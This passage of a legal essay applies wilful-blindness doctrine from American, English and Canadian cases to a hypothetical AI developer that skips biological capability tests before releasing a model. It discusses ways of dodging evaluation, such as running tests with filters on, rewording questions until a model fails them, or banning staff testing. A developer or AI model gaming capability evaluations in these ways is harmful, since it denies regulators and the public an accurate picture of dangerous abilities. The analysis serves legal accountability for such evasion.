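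The two systems are closer on specificity, because an American prosecutor must also name the fact the defendant thought highly probable. The Ninth Circuit has approved a version of its deliberate ignorance instruction for a defendant who knew there was a high probability of asbestos in a condominium's ceilings and avoided learning the truth. Knowing that old buildings often contain asbestos would be much weaker evidence than having reason to suspect those particular ceilings.

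English courts accept vaguer suspicions when the question is whether someone was dishonest. In *Grosvenor*, the High Court asked whether the solicitor suspected that the deals "might not be wholly proper" and deliberately failed to check. Hailsham Chambers notes that, in the judge's view, the solicitor did not need to suspect any specific wrongdoing. The law-firm note *Dispute resolution case law update* (2019), on an earlier Court of Appeal case, explains that suspicions too weak for blind-eye knowledge can still be one factor in judging a person's honesty. Someone suing Larkfield for dishonesty in England could therefore rely on Larkfield's general worries, even if these would not prove blind-eye knowledge of the model's ability.

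### Which warning signs point to this model

A warning helps a prosecutor more if it concerns the model Larkfield is about to release and the ability at issue in the case. Courts often refer to "red flags", but Simons complains that they do so without explaining the term. The ranking below is therefore an inference from *Global-Tech* and *The Star Sea*, and it assumes the model is not yet on sale.

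| Warning sign, strongest first | Does it concern this model? | Does it concern this ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result on a cheap screening test | Yes | Closely, through proxy tasks |
| Outside researcher's report | Only if the researcher had early access | Yes, if it includes the model's answers |
| Staff memo | Yes, if the writer has used the model | Depends on the wording |
| Predecessor near the threshold | No, but it concerns a close relative | Yes |
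| Rival's published result on a similar model | No | Yes |
| Incident | Usually an older model or a rival's | Often unclear |
| General warnings about AI | No | No |

The screening test comes first because it tests the new model itself on biology. A positive result still does not prove uplift, because a model can answer virology questions correctly without enabling a novice to do the laboratory work. It is better evidence that Larkfield suspected a narrower ability, such as giving correct instructions for a single step.

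An outside report or a staff memo could belong almost anywhere in the table, depending on what it says. If an employee writes that the new model, with its filters off, corrected her mistake in a virology protocol, the memo concerns both the model and the ability. If she writes that the company is moving too fast and somebody will get hurt, it concerns AI risk in general. A specific memo is also useful in court because it proves that at least one person at the company held the belief, whereas jurors have to infer from a test score what the people who read it thought.

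Mythos 5 is a real example of a near-threshold predecessor, because Anthropic judged only hesitantly that it fell below the threshold for novel weapons. A developer that has recorded such doubts about one model and then trained a more capable one has a specific reason to suspect the new model. If it released the new model untested, it could point out that the previous one fell below the threshold, and a jury would have to decide how much that had actually reassured the developer.

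A rival's result requires a longer inference. Anthropic's September 2026 statement about known weapons is a specific warning about the ability, and it should worry another developer whose model does equally well on public science benchmarks. But the two models may differ in ways the benchmarks do not show. For instance, Larkfield might have removed virology papers from its training data.

Incidents rank low in the table only because the new model has not yet caused any. If the police find that a poisoner used Larkfield's previous model, that shows people try to misuse such models, but the poisoner may have learned everything important elsewhere. After release, a confirmed case in which the new model itself supplied the missing instructions would rank at the top, and a company that kept selling the model unchanged would struggle to claim ignorance of what it could do.

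### Larkfield's numbers

Some invented figures illustrate how these signs combine. Suppose Larkfield's staff think that 20% of new models of this size would be over the threshold, and start with that as the chance for theirs. They then remember that the last model came close. They judge that a near miss like this precedes 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, which makes it three times as common before a dangerous model. Statisticians call this ratio of three the likelihood ratio.

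Finally, somebody spends an afternoon running the automated biology questions, and the result is positive. This screen flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. The table shows the results for 100 imaginary models at both steps.

| What Larkfield has seen | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that its model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| A near-threshold predecessor | 12 | 16 | 43% |
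| The predecessor and a positive screen | 9.6 | 3.2 | 75% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25 to 1. Multiplying by 3 for the predecessor gives 0.75 to 1, or 43%. The screen's likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, which is 4. Multiplying by 4 gives 3 to 1, or 75%. A negative screen would have lowered the chance to about 16%, so by skipping it Larkfield also gives up evidence that might have reduced its suspicion.

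Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among models that are equally dangerous or equally safe, knowing the predecessor's result would not help you predict the screen's. That may be false. If Larkfield used the same textbook questions on both models, and those questions exaggerate what a model can do in practice, the second result partly repeats the first. Cutting the screen's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2 to allow for this would give 60% instead of 75%. The result also depends on the starting figure. Someone who began at 10% would reach only 57% after both signs, while someone who began at 40% would reach 89%.

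On Simons's reading of the Model Penal Code, a 43% chance is too low to count as a high probability, and 75% is probably enough. But courts do not set a percentage, and jurors consider what the defendant believed, not what he should have calculated. A manager who saw both results and sincerely thought the chance was 30% does not meet the suspicion element, even if he calculated badly. The calculation mainly helps jurors judge whether he is being honest about what he believed. An expert witness can tell them that the evidence the manager saw supported a figure of about 75%, and the manager will then have to explain why he thought it was so much lower.

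### The developer that never screens

In this example, Larkfield reaches 75% only because somebody ran the screen. Without the screen it would have stayed at 43%, or at 20% if it had never tested its previous model either. So the less a developer tests, the less it may suspect, and the harder it becomes to prove that it was wilfully blind. A developer that screens a model and then stops is at greater legal risk, because stopping after a bad early result can count as an act of avoidance. A lawyer concerned only with this doctrine might advise a client never to run biological tests on any model.

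That advice would work only if suspicion came solely from tests, but a developer cannot control what other people tell it. *Deepak Bhatia v Christopher Purkiss* (2023), a High Court decision, sets out a trial judge's findings about a mobile-phone trader, which show how outside warnings can be used. Bhatia's company took part in 12 deals that were part of a tax fraud, in which an importer collects value added tax from a buyer and disappears without paying it to the tax authority. The British tax authority had given Bhatia a notice explaining how traders get caught up in this fraud and what they should check, and its officers had visited to warn him of the risks.

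The judge found that Bhatia had deliberately skipped the checks. The deals were also strange. The company released goods to buyers who had not yet paid, its mark-ups were fixed, and there was no sign that anyone had negotiated a price. She inferred from all this that he actually knew of the fraud, so she did not need to consider blind-eye knowledge. He appealed, arguing among other things that she had overlooked evidence in his favour.

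The official notice was a general warning, and the judge did not rely on it alone. It mattered because Bhatia learned from it what the odd features of his own deals meant. A rival's system card or a government bulletin could similarly warn Larkfield that models above a certain score on a public science benchmark tend to give novices real help. If Larkfield's model is above that score, the warning applies to that model in particular. Larkfield will probably know the score even if it avoids every biological test, because customers want to see how a new model performs on science questions.

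Suspicion can also build up in the ordinary course of business. *Bank of India v Morris* arose from a series of odd transactions with BCCI, a bank that was hiding its losses. In the first, BCCI offered Bank of India a £10 million deposit on condition that it lend the same sum to a borrower BCCI chose, with BCCI guaranteeing the loan. The trial judge found that nobody at Bank of India had blind-eye knowledge of the fraud at that stage, but that the official who arranged the second transaction, which had the same main features, had such knowledge by then. A developer that releases several models in a row, each closer to the threshold than the last, may find it similarly hard to keep claiming that it suspected nothing.

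Larkfield could reach 75% without running the screen. Suppose it starts at 43% and a rival publishes a positive result for a similar model. If that result is twice as likely when Larkfield's model is dangerous as when it isn't, the chance of danger rises to 60%. A credible report from an outside researcher, with the same likelihood ratio, raises it to 75%. The two pieces of evidence are less likely to be independent here, because the rival's result may have prompted the researcher. Under the English rule, Larkfield could also object that neither source was about its own model.

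In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Perrier (2025) suggests looking instead at how easily a company could have found out. Perrier scores each way of checking a fact as (1 − e) ÷ (1 + T/T₀), where e is its error rate, T is the time or other resources it requires, and T₀ is a reference amount chosen for the context. With a reference time of one week, a one-day screen that is wrong 20% of the time scores 0.70, while a two-month uplift trial that is wrong 5% of the time scores about 0.10. Perrier argues that if a company deliberately suppresses an easy, reliable test, this could be evidence of a guilty state of mind.

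It could be, but the score measures what Larkfield could have learned, not what anyone there suspected. A company might have access to an excellent test and no idea that it needed one. Perrier's measure fits better with constructive knowledge, which means what a company ought to have known.

The hardest case for the doctrine is a new developer with no earlier models, no biological tests and no interest in what its rivals publish. Jurors may well refuse to believe that anyone building a frontier model in 2026 was so incurious. If they do, the developer was not wilfully blind, however cheap the test was, and a claimant would have to argue negligence instead.

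## When failing to test counts as avoiding the truth

Suppose jurors find that Larkfield's managers believed the new model was very probably over the biological threshold and released it untested. The prosecutor still has to prove the avoidance element, that the managers deliberately kept themselves from finding out. The Supreme Court described this in *Global-Tech* as taking "deliberate actions" to avoid learning a fact. Larkfield's lawyers will reply that the company took no action and simply didn't run a test.

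American appeals courts disagree about how good that reply is. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, generally wants evidence that the defendant acted to avoid learning the truth. The Ninth Circuit accepts that a decision not to investigate can be enough. *Global-Tech* gives some support to each view. Pentalpha's most damaging step was an omission, its failure to tell its lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer. But that omission undermined a patent search that Pentalpha had ordered, which is worse than never ordering one.

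### The changed commuting route

The Seventh Circuit's best-known illustration is *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990). A man named Janis had rented out a house that gamblers used as a wireroom, a place for taking bets by telephone. The house was a short way down a side street off the road Janis took to work, and prosecutors argued that he could easily have driven past to see what was happening there. The court agreed that he could have, but held that his lack of curiosity was not avoidance, because he had done nothing to keep himself from learning the truth. It would have been different if the house had been on the main road and Janis had changed his route for fear of what he might see.

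Judge Richard Posner, who wrote that opinion, applied it again 25 years later in *United States v. Roberto Macias* (2015). Macias had once smuggled migrants across the Mexican border. In 2007 a drug cartel member recruited him, for generous pay, to move money from the United States to Mexico. Macias testified that the recruiter told him the money came from smuggling people, and that he asked nothing more about it. A jury convicted him of conspiring to distribute cocaine, and the trial judge sentenced him to 25 years.

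The trial judge had told jurors that they could find knowledge if Macias strongly suspected the money came from drugs and "deliberately avoided the truth", but not if he merely "failed to make an effort to discover the truth". Posner thought these two statements were in tension. He resolved it by requiring behaviour that jurors could reasonably interpret as an attempt by Macias to avoid having his suspicions confirmed. It would have been enough if a cartel member had offered to tell Macias what the cartel smuggled and Macias had answered "I don't want to know". There was no evidence of anything similar, so the court ordered a new trial on the conspiracy charge.

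Prosecutors had proposed that purely mental avoidance should count, and that Macias had cut off his normal curiosity "by an effort of will". Posner had used that phrase himself in 1990, but he now dismissed it as a judge playing psychologist. He worried that jurors might have convicted Macias only because he was not curious enough.

On this view, a capability evaluation is usually like the side street, because nobody learns the result through ordinary work unless somebody runs the test. A developer that has never tested for biological risk and does not start now is like Janis, who kept to his usual road. But if a developer tests every model before release, testing is its usual road. Larkfield tested its last model, so skipping the evaluation this time looks more like a detour.

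### The boat at San Clemente

In *USA v. Sergio Ramos-Atondo* (2013), the Ninth Circuit heard almost the same excuse as Macias's. Before dawn one day in April 2011, a border agent watched an open boat without lights approach a beach in San Clemente, California. On the beach, another agent arrested four men in dark clothing who had no phones or identification. Agents found the boat abandoned nearby with more than 740 pounds of marijuana, and later found Ramos-Atondo hiding in a public restroom. He and three of the men from the beach argued that they could have believed the boat was carrying migrants.

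Judge Gould, writing for the court, upheld the trial judge's decision to instruct the jury on deliberate ignorance. "A failure to investigate can be a deliberate action," he wrote, if it is intentional and considered. Jurors could infer that the men on the beach had chosen not to ask why they were going to unload packages in the dark, and that Ramos-Atondo, who had come from Mexico in the boat, had chosen not to look inside the packages.

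Nobody in that case changed his route or refused an offer of information, so Gould's statement is hard to reconcile with Posner's. The results are easier to reconcile, because a witness testified that he had told two of the men on the beach that the job involved marijuana, whereas Macias said his recruiter had told him the opposite.

The Ninth Circuit has kept this position, mostly in short rulings that do not bind later courts. In *United States v. Galvez-Machado* (2016), strangers had offered a man $200 to unload a boat on a deserted beach at midnight, and the court held that a jury could treat his failure to inquire as deliberate ignorance. In *United States v. Nava* (2017), a man agreed to carry two wheels of cheese, which contained methamphetamine, a few blocks across the Mexican border and return them to the person who had just given them to him. The court said that failing to investigate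 such an odd arrangement could count as deliberate action. In *United States v. Garza* (March 2026), it cited *Ramos-Atondo* again when it upheld the conviction of a woman who had admitted being suspicious about a package.

These rulings all concern whether the evidence was enough for the trial judge to put deliberate ignorance to the jury, so they do not mean that anyone who fails to investigate is wilfully blind. For Larkfield, much would depend on whether anybody made a decision. If the managers discussed the biological evaluation, recognised what it would probably show and chose not to run it, a jury in California could find that they acted deliberately. If they never thought of running it, they were at most negligent.

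The best argument for Posner's stricter rule is that active avoidance is better evidence of a person's motives than inaction. A long detour around a house is hard to explain unless the person taking it fears what he would see there. Someone who never turns down the side street may be afraid, but he may also be incurious or late for work. Companies, however, tend to leave better evidence of their thinking than individuals do. The minutes of Larkfield's meeting, or a draft test plan with a line struck out, could show that managers considered a test and dropped it. Jurors could then infer what the managers intended without evidence of a detour. Without such records, there is a real danger that jurors would punish the company merely for failing to discover what it should have.

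### The scrapyard that did not check

The Ninth Circuit's rule also has limits, which helped a company in *United States v. Pacific Hide & Fur Depot, Inc.* (1985). Anthony Kennedy wrote the opinion, and later dissented in *Global-Tech* as a Supreme Court justice.

Pacific Hide ran scrapyards in the north-western United States. In 1980, electrical transformers containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, were found at several of its yards, and the company settled with the Environmental Protection Agency. It told its managers not to accept any more transformers containing PCBs. Investigators later found hundreds of metal boxes around a pit at its yard in Pocatello, Idaho. These were capacitors, another kind of electrical equipment, and many were leaking fluid that contained PCBs. Most had arrived years before Pacific Hide bought the yard. An expert would have recognised the fluid, but the manager,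 William Knick, had not had it checked. He had told an employee to bury some of the boxes.

A jury convicted Knick and the company of knowingly breaking the rules on PCBs, after the trial judge told jurors that deliberate avoidance could count as knowledge. The Ninth Circuit reversed the convictions. Kennedy wrote that it was not enough for a defendant to have "recklessly disregarded the truth, or negligently failed to inquire". Head office had warned Knick about transformers but not about capacitors, which look quite different, and prosecutors had not shown that he knew what a capacitor was. Knick had also left leaking boxes in plain view when he knew the agency was investigating. Kennedy thought the burial, if it was evidence of anything, was evidence of actual knowledge. He also required proof that the defendants had stayed ignorant to give themselves a defence, but the Ninth Circuit has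 since dropped that requirement.

Even without that condition, Pacific Hide would have a good case today, because there was so little evidence that Knick suspected the capacitors. An AI developer might be in his position if it tested its chat model for biological risk and never considered that its separate protein-design tool might be dangerous too. Larkfield is not in that position, because its staff know what they have built and had virologists examine the previous version.

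Prosecutors also relied on Knick's remark to an investigator that there are some things "you just don't want to know". The remark sounds like the answer Posner later imagined for Macias, but the court gave it no weight because Knick was talking about the disposal of transformer parts that contained no PCBs. Similarly, a manager's message that she would "rather not know" could damage Larkfield only if it was about this model's biological abilities.

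### When not asking is a violation of duty

In *Macias*, Posner made an exception to his own rule for circumstances in which it is unnatural for someone not to ask. Failing to ask then amounts to shirking responsibility or to "a violation of duty", and may be equivalent to evasive action. The exception did not cover Macias because his job was to move money, which he could do without knowing where the money came from.

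The Seventh Circuit relied on the exception in *United States v. William Mikaitis* (2022). Mikaitis, a hospital doctor, let a weight-loss clinic order diet pills under his federal drug registration. The man who ran the clinic was not a doctor. Once a week Mikaitis came to collect $1,750 in cash and review four to eight patient charts. Over about two years the clinic ordered more than 530,000 pills under his registration and gave drugs to many patients whose charts he never saw.

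Some of Mikaitis's conduct was avoidance even by Posner's standard. He always came in by a side door, went straight to the manager's office and, in his own words, "didn't look anywhere in the clinic". He also redirected deliveries of pills from his hospital office to the clinic, so he no longer saw them arrive. But Judge Manion held that his failure to ask questions counted too. A doctor who had put his licence at stake had "heightened obligations to inquire", and Mikaitis had not asked who was seeing the patients or why the clinic needed so many pills.

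In August 2026 the court went further in *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026; opinion available through LAW.co). Musselman, a chiropractor, owned a practice that overcharged Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. One treatment was a small device that staff stuck to a patient's ear in five to ten minutes and that fell off after about a week. The practice billed it under a code for surgically implanted devices. Medicare paid about $6,500 for each device, which cost the practice $500 or less. Six employees separately raised concerns with Musselman about the code. One sent her an article warning that the sellers of these devices recommended false codes.

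She asked the manufacturer, who referred her to a consultant at his company, and the consultant told her that the code was correct. She did not ask Medicare or an independent billing expert. Her lawyers argued that someone who asks questions cannot be burying her head in the sand, but Judge Maldonado wrote that defendants cannot protect themselves by taking "steps that are obviously not going to produce real answers". The court assumed that the evidence of physical avoidance was thin but still upheld the convictions, because an owner who was a chiropractor and oversaw the billing had a heightened obligation to investigate such warnings.

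*Musselman* is the most helpful of these decisions for prosecuting a developer that did not test, but it has limits. The trial judge had called the instruction "a close call", and the appeals court deferred to him. The court also kept an earlier ruling that a man buying a gun did not have to ask a lawyer whether he could legally own one, because that would have been "above-and-beyond behavior". It distinguished the case of another defendant, who had made several genuine attempts to find out the age of a person he was talking to online and had no other way to check.

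A statute that requires testing could give Larkfield a duty to ask. But the heightened obligations of Mikaitis and Musselman came largely from their expertise and their control over the business, and Larkfield's senior staff have both. Larkfield has also published a framework with a biological threshold, which means little unless somebody checks models against it. Its lawyers could answer that a voluntary framework creates no legal duty and that an evaluation takes far more work than asking a question. The argument about effort is strong for an uplift trial but weak for the automated biology questions, which take an afternoon and are natural and obvious ones for a company in Larkfield's position to ask.

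### Canada: declining to inquire

Canadian courts treat a refusal to inquire as the standard form of wilful blindness. In *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985), a man broke into his former partner's home and threatened her, and she submitted to sex because she feared for her life. The trial judge acquitted him of rape because he had honestly believed that she consented. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he had been wilfully blind. It said that wilful blindness arises when someone realises he needs to inquire but declines to because he does not want to know the truth. This definition does not require him to take active steps to avoid information.

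*R. v. Jorgensen* (1995) applied the doctrine to a seller of products. Prosecutors had charged the owner of an adult video shop with knowingly selling obscene tapes. The court held that he had to know about, or be wilfully blind to, the particular scenes that made the tapes obscene. Knowing generally that they showed explicit sex was not enough. A shopkeeper who suspects that a tape contains such scenes, and doesn't watch it to avoid finding out, can be wilfully blind. The court found that this owner, whose tapes had been approved by a provincial film board, was not wilfully blind, and acquitted him.

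An untested model is in some ways like an unwatched tape. The seller has it and can find out what it contains if he takes the time. Under the reasoning in *Jorgensen*, Larkfield would not have to test every model for everything, but it could not skip testing this one to avoid confirming what its managers suspected.

In *R. v. Briscoe* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada distinguished wilful blindness from carelessness. Briscoe had driven a group of people and a 13-year-old girl to a golf course, where some of them raped and murdered her. He told police he had said the others could do what they wanted, but not around him, because he did not want to see anything. The trial judge acquitted him for lack of knowledge. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court that he should face a new trial, because the judge had not considered wilful blindness. But it stressed that a failure to inquire may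 be evidence only of recklessness or criminal negligence. Wilful blindness requires deliberate ignorance, which in practice means the person suppressed a suspicion he actually had.

Canadian law is therefore close to the Ninth Circuit's position. Both can treat inaction as avoidance but require evidence that it was a choice. Posner would probably have accepted Briscoe's remark as such evidence too.

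### Company policies against looking

Patent law has the closest existing parallel to a company rule against testing. American courts can triple the damages against a company that infringes a patent wilfully, and wilful infringement requires some form of knowledge. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages*, some organisations have therefore prohibited reviewing other people's patents. Like a developer that fears its own test results, they have an incentive to avoid knowledge, because what their engineers read may later help to prove what the company knew.

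Judge Gilstrap, a federal trial judge in Texas, considered such a policy in *Motiva Patents, LLC v. Sony Corporation et al* (2019). Motiva claimed that HTC's virtual-reality headsets infringed its patents on tracking a user's movements. It alleged that HTC had a policy of not reviewing others' patents and had told its employees not to read them. The judge refused HTC's request to throw out the claims, holding that creating a policy that prohibits review is a "deliberate action" of the kind *Global-Tech* requires, and that the alleged instructions to staff were also enough on their own.

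Josh Landau, a lawyer for a technology industry association, attacked the ruling in *New E.D. Texas Ruling Is Vicarious Victory for Trolls* (Patent Progress, 2019). He argued that an omission has legal consequences only where there is a duty to act, and that nobody has a duty to search for patents before selling a product. In his view, HTC had simply decided not to search. He also thought the ruling put manufacturers in an impossible position, because a company would infringe wilfully whether it skipped the search or searched and found the patent.

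Landau is right that failing to search for patents should not normally count as avoidance, but Motiva had alleged more than that. If an engineer comes across a rival's patent at work and her employer orders her not to read it, the employer has prevented information from reaching the company, much as Janis would have done by changing his route. The company's position is also less impossible than Landau suggests. A company that finds a relevant patent can redesign the product or pay for a licence, just as a developer that gets a bad test result can strengthen its safeguards.

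His stronger worry is about companies that have no particular reason to suspect infringement. Gilstrap said little about whether HTC believed it was probably infringing Motiva's patents. Colm Connolly, a Delaware judge, focused on that question in *VLSI Technology LLC v. Intel Corporation* (2020). VLSI alleged that Intel forbade its employees to read outsiders' patents and that employees had admitted the purpose was to avoid triple damages. Connolly had already accepted that Intel plausibly knew the two patents at issue existed, but he still refused to let VLSI add claims about Intel's conduct before the lawsuit. He reasoned that a general policy covering thousands of patents did not suggest that Intel thought it was probably infringing these two.

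Connolly did not rule out that a ban on reading counts as avoidance. VLSI failed on the suspicion element. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Texas court had taken a similar view of an alleged Motorola policy in 2016, finding nothing to suggest that Motorola believed infringement was highly probable. A ban on looking may therefore prove avoidance, but it does not prove that the company suspected anything in particular. That distinction would help Larkfield less than it helped Intel, because a rule against running biological tests on one model, adopted soon after the previous model came close to the threshold, is much more specific than a rule about every patent in an industry.

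All of these rulings came before any trial, and most came at the pleading stage, when a judge must accept the claimant's factual allegations as true. HTC may have had no such policy. Gilstrap decided only that the claim was plausible enough for Motiva to demand documents. Other trial judges don't have to follow him, and a jury that heard the evidence might interpret the policy differently. Wolters Kluwer expects jurors to consider why the company adopted the policy, how strictly it enforced it and what others in the industry do. In a separate case past the pleading stage, a Delaware judge declined to rule for Intel without a trial, but doubted that jurors would find an atmosphere of turning "a blind eye" to patents bad enough to justify increased damages.

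### Six ways of not testing

Larkfield could avoid a clear result in several ways, some much riskier than others. The table shows how the courts would probably treat each one if Larkfield's managers already believe the model is very probably over the threshold and have no innocent explanation.

| What Larkfield does | Avoidance in the Seventh Circuit? | Avoidance in the Ninth Circuit or Canada? |
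|---|---|---|
| Never plans a test | No, unless it had a duty to ask | Yes, if managers considered testing and decided against it |
| Cancels a planned test | Probably | Yes |
| Stops after a bad early result | Yes | Yes |
| Tests weakly on purpose | Yes, if the test obviously could not give a real answer | Yes |
| Refuses outside testers | Unclear, but yes if it turns away finished results | Yes, if nobody inside runs the tests either |
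| Forbids staff to test | Yes | Yes |

The courts differ most over a developer that never plans a test. In the Seventh Circuit, its lawyers could cite the sentence in the jury instruction that protects a defendant who "failed to make an effort to discover the truth". The Ninth Circuit's model instruction has no such sentence, though it does protect a defendant who was merely careless. But even in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, a prosecutor needs evidence that somebody chose not to test, and a company that never wrote a test plan may have no document that shows this choice.

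A cancellation provides that document. It shows that one person thought the test worth running and another called it off on a particular day, perhaps the day after the benchmark scores came in. Larkfield could say that the release date had moved and there was no longer time, but that would be more convincing for the two-month uplift trial than for the automated questions. If it cancelled both, the jury would want to know why it had not kept the automated questions, which were quick to run.

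Stopping after a bad early result is worse, because Larkfield would have started testing and then stopped because of what it found. Staff at a Connecticut factory did something similar in *United States v. Robert H. Hopkins* (1995). The factory's permit required it to send a weekly wastewater sample to an outside laboratory, which checked whether it contained too much zinc. Staff tested each sample themselves first. If Tuesday's sample contained too much zinc, Hopkins, the vice-president for manufacturing, had them throw it away and take another on Wednesday. In 54 of 78 weeks the sample went to the laboratory later than Tuesday. If the readings were still high towards the end of the week, the staff diluted the sample with tap water or ran it through a coffee filter. On 25 to 30 occasions, when his subordinate reported that he had finally produced a good sample this way, Hopkins replied,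 "I know nothing, I hear nothing." The federal appeals court in New York upheld his convictions and rejected his challenge to the jury instruction on deliberate ignorance.

The case against Hopkins is stronger than one against Larkfield would be, because a permit required the samples and he had ordered much of the tampering himself. But a developer that kept rewording its biology questions until the model failed them, and filed only the last score, would be doing much the same thing as Hopkins.

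A bad early result also changes what the prosecutor has to argue. Larkfield actually knows from the screen that the model can answer those questions, but it may still not know whether the model gives novices meaningful help in a laboratory. The Seventh Circuit does not allow a deliberate ignorance instruction when the evidence points only to actual knowledge, though it does when jurors could reasonably find either. A careful prosecutor would therefore allege actual knowledge of the narrow ability and deliberate ignorance of the broader one.

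Weak testing is harder to judge, because every capability evaluation has limits. The question after *Musselman* is whether Larkfield genuinely tried to find out what its model can do. Suppose it has three weeks and runs the automated tests properly, with the filters off and good supporting tools, but has no time for an uplift trial. It has tried to find out, and a court should not treat the missing trial as avoidance. Now suppose it leaves the safety filters on, gives the model one attempt at each question and removes the virology section. Its managers know the model will refuse most of the questions, so they would learn almost nothing about its capabilities from a reassuring score, and they could not honestly rely on that score to believe the model was safe.

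Refusing outside testers can be innocent, or it can be a way to avoid the truth. If a research group asks for early access and Larkfield says no, it may be protecting its trade secrets, or it may already have run the same tests itself, in which case it has avoided nothing. The refusal would look worse if Larkfield had no biologists of its own and turned away the only people able to do the work. It would be much harder to explain if the researchers had already tested a preview version and offered to send their report, and a manager told them not to. That exchange would be nearly the same as the one Posner imagined between Macias and the cartel.

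A ban on testing by staff most resembles the policy in *Motiva*. Engineers who work with a model every day will sometimes try it on hard scientific questions out of curiosity, and a ban prevents them from finding anything. But a developer can have a good reason to restrict these tests, since the results may include working instructions for making a pathogen. It might allow only a small team of vetted biologists to run them. The company still gets the results under such a rule, so it is not avoiding them. If Larkfield announces the same rule but never appoints the team, the rule amounts to a ban because no one is allowed to run the tests.

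## Whether the reason for not testing matters in law

So far Larkfield's managers have had no innocent explanation for skipping the biological evaluation. Real managers usually have several reasons for such a decision, and only some concern lawsuits. Some American courts have required, besides suspicion and avoidance, that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence later. Under this motive requirement, a company that skipped a test only to meet a release date was not wilfully blind, however strong its suspicions were.

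### The aunt's car: *United States v. Heredia*

The fullest judicial argument about motive is in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Heredia was driving from Nogales, on the Mexican border, to Tucson with her two children, her mother and an aunt when agents stopped her at a checkpoint. The car smelled strongly of perfume, and the agents found 349 pounds of marijuana surrounded by dryer sheets in the trunk.

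The car belonged to another aunt, Belia. Before setting off, Heredia had noticed a smell of detergent and asked about it. Belia said she had spilled fabric softener, but Heredia did not believe her. At trial Heredia admitted she had suspected drugs, because her mother, who had no job, was nervous and carrying a lot of cash. But she said she had become suspicious only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over.

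The jury convicted her under an instruction that contained only the two usual elements. She argued on appeal that the instruction needed the third element, because without it juries would convict people who had failed to investigate only because investigating was unsafe or impractical.

Eleven of the fifteen judges voted to uphold the conviction, and ten of those joined an opinion by Judge Alex Kozinski, who found little authority for the motive requirement. The court in *Jewell* had guessed that Jewell wanted to avoid responsibility if the marijuana was found, but it had approved a jury instruction that omitted motive. The requirement first appeared in a 1977 dissent by Anthony Kennedy. Later opinions, including Kennedy's own in the scrapyard case, adopted it with little explanation, and the majority overruled them on this point.

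Kozinski reasoned that the doctrine identifies when a person has enough information to count as knowing something, and that her reason for not confirming it does not change how much information she had. He wrote that an innocent motive is no more a defence to the knowledge element of a crime than to any other element.

He thought the avoidance element already protected people in the position Heredia described. A deliberate choice is intentional and fully considered, so a choice influenced by "coercion, exigent circumstances or lack of meaningful choice" is not deliberate. The trial judge could have explained this to the jury, but Heredia had not asked him to.

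Motive therefore still matters somewhat under the majority's rule. To decide whether Heredia acted deliberately, jurors had to decide whether she kept driving because she was afraid to stop on the highway. Kozinski noted that they might have believed her account of when she became suspicious but not her explanation about safety. But few reasons can excuse a failure to look, and saving money is not one of them.

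### The mother's suitcase and the FedEx parcel

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld voted to uphold the conviction only because Heredia's lawyer had not objected to the wording of the instruction at trial. He would have required jurors to find that she chose not to confirm her belief so that she could deny knowledge if caught. He relied on the same Glanville Williams passage that the *Jewell* majority had used for its limit. Williams added there that wilful blindness requires, in effect, that the defendant "intended to cheat the administration of justice". The Supreme Court left that sentence out when it quoted the passage in *Global-Tech*.

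Kleinfeld mainly objected that the majority had created a duty to investigate other people's crimes, which Congress had never enacted. In his view, a man who thinks his mother has marijuana in her suitcase should not have to search her clothes before he puts it in the car. FedEx doesn't open every parcel, and bus companies don't search the luggage of suspicious-looking passengers, because doing so would take time and money and lose them goodwill. He argued that the majority's rule apparently made these companies felons, since none of those reasons is coercion or an emergency.

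Kozinski's answer about FedEx was that a company carrying tens of thousands of parcels a day knows that a few contain drugs, but does not think it highly probable that any particular parcel does. If a parcel is leaking white powder and FedEx carries it without checking, he thought, FedEx may rightly be liable. A positive screening result on Larkfield's new model is like the white powder, because it gives Larkfield a reason to suspect that particular model.

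That answer does not work for the suitcase example, because the son suspects the specific suitcase he is carrying. If his suspicion is strong enough, the majority's rule allows a jury to convict him. Many people would find that harsh, since he has a decent reason for not looking. But the example gives little support to an AI developer, which can test a model it built without going through anyone else's belongings.

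The four dissenters, led by Judge Susan Graber, wanted to abandon the doctrine. They pointed out that Congress can write a broader offence when it wants one, and listed statutes that cover anyone who "knows or has reasonable cause to believe" a fact, including one on dangerous biological agents. If a statute about AI models used those words, prosecutors would not have to prove that a developer avoided learning the fact, so the dispute about motive would not arise.

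### Which courts still require a motive

The majority counted three other federal appeals courts, the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits, as having adopted the motive requirement. The legal philosopher Sarch cites the same three in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), part of his book on the doctrine. He reports that the Second, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits, like the Ninth, accept the two-element rule, and that the First and Fourth have contradicted themselves. In his later survey, Simons names only the First and Eleventh as appearing to require a motive.

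| Circuit | Decisions that mention a motive | Signs that it may not be required |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth | *Willis* (2002) | *Florez* (2004) describes deliberate ignorance without it; not on Simons's list |
| Tenth | *Delreal-Ordones* (2000) | Not on Simons's list |
| Eleventh | *Puche* (2003), *Crabtree* (2018) | *Mathauda* (2014) states the test without it |
| First | *Brandon* (1994), *Griffin* (2008) | *Anthony* (2008) |
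| Fourth | *Ebert* (1999) | *Jinwright* (2012) |

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, is therefore the most likely of the three circuits listed in *Heredia* to still require a motive. Simons thinks the differences between circuits have narrowed, perhaps because of *Global-Tech*. The Supreme Court listed only two elements in that case, and the Ninth Circuit cited it in 2013 to support its own rule. But the justices were describing what the circuits had in common and did not consider whether to add a third element.

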